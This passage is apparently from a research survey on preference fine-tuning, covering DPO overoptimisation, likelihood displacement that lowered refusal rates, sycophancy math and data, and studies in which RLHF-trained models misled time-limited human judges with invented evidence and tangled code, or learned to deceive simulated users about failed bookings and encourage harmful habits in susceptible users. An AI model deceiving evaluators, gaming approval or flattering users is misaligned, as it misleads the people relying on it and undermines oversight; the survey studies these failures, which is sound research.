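Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, were the first to measure overoptimisation in these methods systematically. They taught open Pythia models of three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) to summarise, then trained each size with each of the three losses at seven penalty strengths. Each run made one pass through about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. They then used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

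For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL distance and then fell. Most runs with a weak penalty did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse while the KL distance kept growing. IPO moved the policy less at the same penalty strength and declined less. The 1B model moved much further than the larger ones and began to decline almost at once, whereas the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. A larger DPO policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models are harder to overoptimise, which may help explain why larger models did better here even though larger policies peaked sooner in the creative-writing experiment.

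The curve that OpenAI's researchers fitted to reinforcement learning in 2022 also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL distance, did about as well as OpenAI's curve, so the data are stronger evidence for a rise and then a fall in win rate than for an exact formula.

People had labelled the comparisons but GPT-4 judged the results, so the policies may only have been moving from GPT-4's preferences towards people's. A later experiment suggests this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used one gold reward model both to label pairs of Reddit summaries and to judge policies built on Llama-3.2-3B. With β at 0.01, DPO's performance still peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then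 declined.

DPO policies tend to write longer answers as training goes on, which could explain the decline in win rate, so Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8B model with a correction for length. The correction changed the win rate achievable at each KL distance, but the decline remained and may have got worse. Length is therefore at most one of the features that DPO exaggerates. Length accounted for more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the other two.

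A developer cannot find the peak by watching the training statistics. In the Pythia runs, neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the implicit reward ranked answers was closely related to the win rate. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found that stopping DPO at its lowest loss on held-out comparisons picks a suboptimal checkpoint. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, compared 17 Llama-2 runs trained with various preference losses and settings. Runs that ranked held-out answers more accurately tended to have lower win rates against the base model, as judged by an outside reward model (a rank correlation of −0.78).

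### Why probability moves to answers nobody judged

The DPO loss depends on the two compared answers only through the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one that people preferred, one that they rejected and one that nobody has judged. The reference policy gives the first two equal probability. Here are two policies that training might produce, with β at 0.1:

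| | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | Ratio of preferred to rejected | DPO loss | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.626 | 0.15 |
| Second policy | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.626 | 1.16 |

The first policy has learned the preference shown in the comparison. The second has the same loss, but it gives the unseen answer nine times in ten and the preferred answer a fifth as often as before. This does no harm if the unseen answer is excellent, but the data contain no evidence about its quality.

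Reinforcement learning would treat the two policies differently. The second policy would keep producing the unseen answer during training, the reward model would score it, and the penalty would be based on 1.16 nats instead of 0.15. DPO normally draws no answers from the policy, so neither check applies. Its equivalence to the usual objective assumes that the comparisons cover all the answers, but real datasets have only about two answers per prompt.

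*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the compared answers. Each answer's term in that penalty is proportional to t log t, where t is the answer's probability divided by its reference probability. This term is lowest at t = 1/e rather than at t = 1. So if some unseen answer has at least as high a reward as both compared answers, the best policy under that objective cuts each compared answer to about 37% of its reference probability or less.

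The loss allows this movement but does not require it. To see what happens in practice, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison between two paths through a tree of choices. Training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the data. Repeated DPO runs also distributed this probability differently, as expected if the loss does not determine where it goes.

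Drift may have causes besides unseen answers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can reverse preferences and lower the true reward when no policy the network can represent corresponds to that reward. The result then depends heavily on which pairs the dataset contains.

### Likelihood displacement

In large models, DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answers as well as the rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the probability shifts to equally good answers and catastrophic when it shifts to much worse ones.

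Their simplest case has one prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. This happened because the model represents each word as a vector, and training pushes the model's internal state along the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" have much in common, including their negative meaning, and the subtraction removes most of what they share. The remaining direction can favour a word with the opposite meaning.

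The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. The training lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike in the model's internal representation raised the refusal rate.

However, a falling likelihood is not always a bad sign. Developers usually train the reference policy on the preferred answers first, so almost any movement away from it makes those answers less likely. In the Pythia runs, the win rate at first improved as the likelihood of the preferred answers fell, and declined only later. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) report in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that a few tokens (words or word fragments) account for much of the fall. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,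 the log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in an answer typically lost about 10. A drop of 10 nats in one token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, even if the policy would now write something almost identical.

### Collapse onto a single token

Probability can also concentrate on one token until the model writes nothing else. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses for a driving agent. On 600 new lists, it put the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when it wrote a response itself, it nearly always ended up repeating "textt", a fragment the base model almost never used. Of 17 base models trained with the same loss, 14 ended up repeating either one fragment or forms of one word.

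Training had shifted the model's internal state in the same direction for both good and bad responses. In the four collapsing runs that the researchers measured, this shift lowered the scores of both by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3, so it had little effect on a loss based on the gap. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the base model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not.

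Ordinary DPO did not collapse. It sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, so at β = 0.1 the pressure to widen the log-ratio gap nearly vanishes once the gap reaches 50 nats, or about 0.3 nats per token for an average answer of 182 tokens. The loss that caused the collapse averages over tokens instead, and its pressure continues until the gap is about 42 nats per token. For SimPO, a popular variant without a reference policy, the pressure stops at about 2.4 nats per token. SimPO did not collapse at its usual settings, but when the researchers updated all the weights of two base models for three times as long, at least 80% of the samples were repetitive or nearly empty.

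These figures may also help explain why DPO looks robust in some experiments and fragile in others. Li and colleagues' DPO policy, trained with a β of 0.1, beat its base model on 68% of prompts, and on 66% after three times as much training. The steep declines in the summary experiments came with weaker penalties. A β of 0.01 lets the gap grow ten times as wide as a β of 0.1 does before the pressure to widen it fades.

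### Whether newer variants remove the decline

Some newer variants have prevented the decline for as long as their designers trained them, but largely by keeping the policy from changing. Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which doubles the penalty on an answer each time the answer's probability halves. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries with β at 0.01 and had GPT-4 compare each policy with the model it started from.

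| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoids the fall, but its win rate of 51% after four passes of training is almost no improvement. DPO's best result was hardly better, so this experiment does not show whether SquaredPO would preserve a large gain.

Nguyen and colleagues weight each comparison by how likely the current policy is to give the two answers, relative to the reference policy. As the policy assigns less probability to the compared answers, the weights shrink and training gradually stops. With a weak penalty, this happens at a KL distance of about 30 nats. They liken the effect to early stopping. Of the older remedies they tested under the same penalty, only a chi-squared penalty prevented the decline. A length correction and an added term for imitating the preferred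 answers did not.

There is better evidence that the method of Barla and colleagues keeps its gains. They train several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and favour answers that are likely under all of them. Plain DPO's performance rose and then fell on every base model they tested, while the combined policy's rose and levelled off. At its best, the combined policy beat its starting model 76% of the time on Llama and 87% on Mistral, another open model. However, each extra policy leaves less data for every policy, and using too many made the results worse on two of the models.

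Remedies for displacement do not necessarily prevent collapse. Im and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the pair's total probability near its starting value, which would rule out the second policy in the three-answer example. The penalty reduced displacement and improved answers in their own tests. But in Li and colleagues' driving experiment, that method and two others meant to keep the preferred answer likely still left 71 to 81% of the displaced probability on a single token.

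The most direct way to deal with unseen answers is to collect judgements on what the policy currently writes, which requires new sampling and labelling throughout training. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison by Tang and colleagues in which this online training gave better results than training on a fixed dataset at the same KL distance, but it too eventually overoptimised.

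## When preference training makes a model agree with false beliefs

Win rates and gold scores show that answers get worse under strong optimisation, but not which bad habits are becoming more common. One possibility is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user even when this goes against accuracy or good judgement. For example, if a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think it does, a sycophantic model agrees, although the belief is false. Researchers often suspect that preference fine-tuning causes sycophancy, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

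Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the exact condition under which optimising a reward makes a behaviour more common. The condition may or may not be met, so whether preference fine-tuning increases sycophancy has to be measured.

### The covariance condition

Take one prompt that contains a false belief. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the belief and 0 if it does not. The best policy under the usual objective is the reference policy reweighted by w(y) = exp(r(x, y)/β). The new share of agreeing answers is therefore E[g·w]/E[w], where both averages run over the reference policy's answers. Subtracting the old share, E[g], gives

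change in share = (E[g·w] − E[g]·E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(g, w) / E[w]

The denominator is always positive, so agreement becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exponentiated reward among the reference policy's answers. The same formula applies if g instead marks answers that correct the user or get the arithmetic right.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the result takes a simpler form. Let m₁ be the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ that of the others. Then

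new odds of agreement = old odds × m₁/m₀

Suppose the reference policy agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one, and the penalty strength β is 0.5. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal of the penalty strength, so in their notation β is 2.) The ratio of the weights is exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.72. This raises the odds of agreeing from 30:70 to about 82:70, so the model agrees 54% of the time.

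If the reference policy agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward gap raises that to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is practically immune to the effect. But that depends on the optimization pressure. At β = 0.1, the same gap multiplies the odds of agreement by 148, which raises the rate from 1% to 60%.

When the penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in share is approximately

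p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of the others) / β

where p is the old share. In the first example this gives a rise of 21 percentage points, against an exact rise of 24. Under weak pressure, then, it's enough to compare two averages. If the reward model scores agreement higher on average, sycophancy goes up.

Best-of-n follows a similar rule, with the weight n·u^(n−1) in place of the exponential. This weight depends only on an answer's rank u, so the margin by which an answer outscores the others doesn't affect its chance of being selected.

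### Rare high scores can reverse the direction

The two averages can be misleading under strong pressure, because the exponential gives a few very high scores much more weight. In a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers score 0 apart from a few that score much higher. If 1% of the corrections score 5, the corrections average only 0.05, so weak pressure favours agreement. The middle column of the table shows what happens to a policy that starts at 30% agreement. The right-hand column swaps the two groups' scores, so the rare high scores belong to agreeing answers.

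| Penalty strength β | Agreement if the rare high scorers are corrections | Agreement if the rare high scorers agree with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 39% | 22% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 93% |

The right-hand column shows the worrying case. A developer who compared averages would find corrections ahead by 0.95 points and would expect sycophancy to fall, as it does at first. The overrated agreeing answers correspond to the rare answer C in Gans's example.

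### From raters' choices to the reward

Optimisation amplifies agreement only if the reward model scores it higher than correction, and the reward model learns its scores from raters' comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first answer. If the reward model fits the raters exactly, the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers is the average of those log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. The gap of 0.5 in the worked example corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, a modest bias.

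Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still receive a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, and the tenth loses 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the reward model scores it slightly lower on average. If the raters' choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the sign of the average log-odds is reliable only when the average is far from zero relative to the error of the fit. If all the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, an average error of two percentage points can shift the average reward gap by as much as 0.22.

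The best-known evidence that raters favour agreement comes from Anthropic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from the company's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a logistic regression on these features, which correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. An answer cannot have both features when the user is wrong, and we can't tell from the regression alone which matters more to raters in that case.

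In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared replies that corrected the user with replies that convincingly agreed. The preference model used for Claude 2 favoured the agreeing reply over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually favoured a correction with an explanation over the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the agreeing replies were the best of 4,096 samples according to a preference model. It shows that raters and reward models can prefer a convincing falsehood to the truth, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary comparisons contain one.

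In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary comparisons from three human preference datasets. They used a language model to grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claims and to judge whether those claims were valid. Their measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

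| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement appears where the user is right. This weakens the explanation that raters just like flattery. The risk remains, however, because a reward model trained on many valid claims could learn to favor agreement in general, including agreement with invalid claims.

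Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might prefer answers that agree with a false belief. A rater may find agreement kinder, even without sharing the belief, or may hold the same misconception and pick the answer that sounds right. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the person who wrote the mistaken question also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings by strangers.

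Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own questions, so the large figure for invalid moral claims in that dataset fits the conjecture. But the overall figure is higher in HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers were told to choose as if they had written the requests. The three datasets also differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters. A proper test would have the author of each prompt and a stranger label the same pair of answers.

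Raters may also share biases unrelated to the user's beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' choices in the same direction. They present a plan to test this hypothesis but have no data yet.

### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from a test set published by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer. In others, the user objects to the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers told a language model to write 64 answers that support the user and 64 that are accurate and correct the user's mistakes. They scored all 128 answers with public reward models that had roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained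 on human comparisons.

On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the reward models gave a higher mean reward to answers that agreed with the false belief than to answers that corrected it. This share was similar for all the reward models, so the larger ones were no better.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to answers from a different model, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) but no preference fine-tuning. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction.

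This result follows partly from the setup, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the test also shows that a gap measured on answers written to instructions predicts the direction for answers that another model gives without those instructions. A version of that model trained with PPO was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the version without preference fine-tuning. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it involves actual training, not just choosing among answers.

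There is reason for some caution about the figure of 30 to 40%. The two groups of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone as well as content, and a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would seem to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. In 1,817 of their 8,339 prompts, the user also suggests the correct answer. If the figure includes those prompts, the share in which the reward model favours agreement with an actual error could be lower. One of their printed examples asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not clearly a false belief.

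### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

The odds formula also shows how to cancel the effect. Suppose training subtracts an amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The weight of each such answer shrinks by a factor of exp(−λ/β), so

new odds of agreement = old odds × (m₁/m₀) × exp(−λ/β)

The odds stay where they were if the last two factors cancel, which happens when

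λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, optimisation would not have increased sycophancy, and λ is zero. In the worked example, λ is 0.5, which equals the reward gap. In the last row of the table of rare high scores, where agreement would rise to 93%, λ is about 1.7, even though corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the policy with the smallest KL distance from the one unpenalised training would reach, among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the reference policy does. This distance splits into two parts, one for the division of probability between agreeing and correcting answers and one for the relative probabilities within each group. The penalty leaves the relative probabilities within each group as unpenalised training would have set them, so the second part is zero. It moves probability from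 agreeing to correcting answers only as far as the constraint requires, which makes the first part as small as possible.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. Setting a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so they suggest a single value that holds average sycophancy steady, though it could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. The penalty also requires a way to detect agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. The detector would itself be a proxy, and training could produce answers that endorse a false belief too subtly for it to detect. A 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, which Shapira and colleagues cite, is somewhat encouraging. Subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling, but this experiment did not train a policy either.

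Even a perfect detector would only hold sycophancy at the level of the reference policy, which may already be high.

### How much was there before

Most developers publish only the finished model, but a few also release the version from each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on three model families released this way. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures how far its personal advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers after each stage.

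| Test | Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
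| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference fine-tuning raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four. Across all nine, sycophancy rose by about a quarter of a point on average. Supervised fine-tuning had much larger effects, adding 27 to 35 points on the advice test. The largest rise in any stage after supervised fine-tuning was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on the opinion test. It came from a final stage of training with verifiable rewards, which used no preference data.

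Yang and colleagues say they cannot rule out that some of the sycophancy came indirectly from preference fine-tuning, because stronger models that had themselves been through it wrote much of the data for supervised fine-tuning. The models they studied are also small by current standards. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that preference fine-tuning creates most sycophancy, and they agree with Sharma and colleagues' 2023 observation that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

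Other studies that follow models through training disagree about when this behaviour starts, partly because they measure different things. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Every pretrained model already shifted its answer towards a claim placed in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. Dropping an answer just because the user objected was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every fine-tuned one.

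Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 model versions from 30 training histories and usually found both behaviours before any fine-tuning. They wrote each model's first answer, whereas Yao and colleagues let each model defend its own, which may explain why their results differ. Later training typically raised or lowered the rate at which a model gave in to a contrary opinion by about 11 percentage points. The pattern of questions on which a model gives way did form during fine-tuning, and most of it was in place by the end of preference fine-tuning.

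Preference fine-tuning can also reduce sycophancy. It moves models towards what people want, as it did in OpenAI's first experiments with summaries, and accuracy is one of the things people want. After preference fine-tuning, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 were each more than five points less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model for best-of-n, the model adopted the user's wrong answers and repeated the user's mistakes less often, though the third kind of sycophancy they measured did not decline. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeated mistakes became more common, as did feedback slanted towards what the user hoped to hear. The covariance condition allows for both increases and decreases, depending on the behaviour, what the starting model already does and how strongly the reward is optimised.

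### Sycophancy from data that do not reward it

OLMo 3 is the awkward case for the explanation by rater bias. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked its 7-billion-parameter version factual questions that it could answer correctly and then objected to its answers. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. (The increase is much larger than in the table above, where the pushback test used different questions and escalating rebuttals.)

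Yet the preference data do not favour agreement with errors. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true.

The cause was the pair of models used to write the answers. In about half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answers are better. They usually are, but the larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one when users push back. DPO makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, so OLMo 3 learned the difference in sycophancy along with the difference in quality.

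Blank and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones. Sycophancy fell to 0.6%, compared with 35% with the original labels. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase, so the contrast with the rejected answers matters.

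The covariance condition still holds here, because it applies to the reward regardless of its source. But the step from raters' preferences to the reward fails. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and a reward fitted separately to each prompt, so nothing learned from one prompt can affect another. Real models generalise across prompts, and OLMo 3 learned to give way under pushback even though the preference pairs it learned this from almost never contain pushback.

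This makes the problem hard to find by reading the data. Removing up to 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs, chosen by a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour, did not reduce the sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that removing 30,000 pairs flagged by a different detector helped only slightly.

Replacing human raters with models is no safeguard either, because a grading rubric can contain the same bias, although Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from rules or models could avoid inheriting raters' biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. For each of 20 values, the researchers trained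 one small Llama model on criteria that emphasised the value and another on criteria that emphasised its opposite. The model trained to emphasise the value agreed inappropriately more often in all 20 cases, by an average of three percentage points. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to increase such agreement. With 20 values chosen at random, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

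For data like OLMo 3's, Blank and colleagues recommend taking the preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. One way to do this is to have a judge choose between answers from a large pool of models, as in Tülu 3. Tülu 3's own DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy on Blank and colleagues' test, but sycophancy more than doubled when they rewrote the preference data with the two Qwen models.

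## Training on the approval of people who can be misled

A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would still reproduce their mistakes. Raters are biased towards answers that agree with them, and they also approve wrong answers that they have no good way to check.

Suppose judges approve a share a of a model's correct answers and a share b of its wrong ones, and the model is correct a share q of the time. Then

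approval = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose judges approve 65% of a model's correct answers and 45% of its wrong ones, and the model is right half the time. Its approval rate is then 55%. Raising accuracy by ten points would raise approval by only two points, because the judges approve correct answers only 20 points more often than wrong ones. Making wrong answers as convincing as correct ones would raise approval by ten points, as much as making every answer correct. The approval score doesn't distinguish between these two ways to raise approval, so which one the model learns depends on which is easier for training to find.

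Experiments with a gold reward model do not measure drift that arises when judges are misled. Detecting it requires tasks whose answers are known independently of the judges.

### Answers judged against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks. In the first, a model read a passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs to solve benchmark problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had an average of 34 tests each.

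They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, people usually tried two or three simple tests on each program, so the programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

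The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer, while the students had ten and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Training barely improved the accuracy of the answers in any of the three setups, but the judges' verdicts changed considerably.

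| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. In the first setup, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

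Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent and used invented quotations and statistics that supported the conclusion. The model's programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic than before, so the judges relied more on running tests, which the programs passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the program the model wrote before training.

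The judges checked the trained model's work with at least as much effort as they had the original model's. They used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### A replication that came out the other way

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, meant to build on this work but found problems in its code. Neither of the reward models for the reading task was given the passage when scoring an answer. The policy was given only the first few hundred tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000, and GPT-4o judged this opening insufficient to answer the question in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward models therefore had no basis for favouring correct answers, and the policy usually had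 no way of finding them, so training could improve almost nothing except persuasiveness. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the original code, the trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the Arena setup with the whole passage visible to both models. For this they needed a newer model that accepts longer texts, Llama 3.1, and they also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

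The missing text explains only part of the result. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They interpret this as evidence that reward hacking disappeared, but a reward that rises while accuracy stays flat is still drift. Nobody showed these answers to human judges, so the answers may have been as misleading as the original ones.

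Wen's team told the replicators that they had limited the information deliberately, to represent judges who have no time to consult a long text. This explanation has some merit, since a person reading at an ordinary speed can get through only about a fifth of one of these passages in three minutes. But a person with the passage at hand can look up a quotation, which the reward models could not do. The 2024 paper also presents its training as standard practice and does not mention the cuts.

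The reading results are therefore good evidence about training on the approval of a judge who cannot see the evidence, but only weak evidence about preference fine-tuning in general. The programming result faces less contrary evidence, mainly because nobody has rerun that experiment. Chandna and colleagues point out that roughly a third of its problem descriptions were also cut short, and that its limit of 384 tokens per program may have encouraged dense code.

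### Ratings from users who differ

Carroll had earlier co-led a study of a different source of approval, the users themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, advice on risky decisions, political questions, and bookings that failed without the user seeing the error. A language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth as good examples for training and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

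The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training, and at first it almost always behaved well. In the first experiments, every user gave high ratings to harmful replies that pleased them. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful habits, agreeing with extreme political views and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

Not all real users reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Susceptible users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged a harmful habit, while the others preferred sound advice. Each conversation came with a short profile of the user. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

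Such a small group can have this effect because the profile is part of the prompt, and the best policy under the usual objective reweights the answers to each prompt separately. That policy therefore doesn't depend on the share of susceptible users. The algorithm in this study, KTO, uses a different loss, but it too can learn different replies for different prompts. In practice, training needs enough examples from these users, and the selection of examples helped here. The best-rated sixteenth is 6.25% of the conversations, so 2% of users could supply nearly a third of the good examples if their ratings were the highest.

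The share does matter if the model cannot tell the groups apart. Suppose a harmful reply raises a susceptible user's rating by g and lowers anyone else's by l, and susceptible users make up a share p of the total. Giving everyone the harmful reply then pays only if

p·g > (1 − p)·l

If p is 2%, g would have to be more than 49 times l. A model that can recognise the susceptible users avoids this loss.

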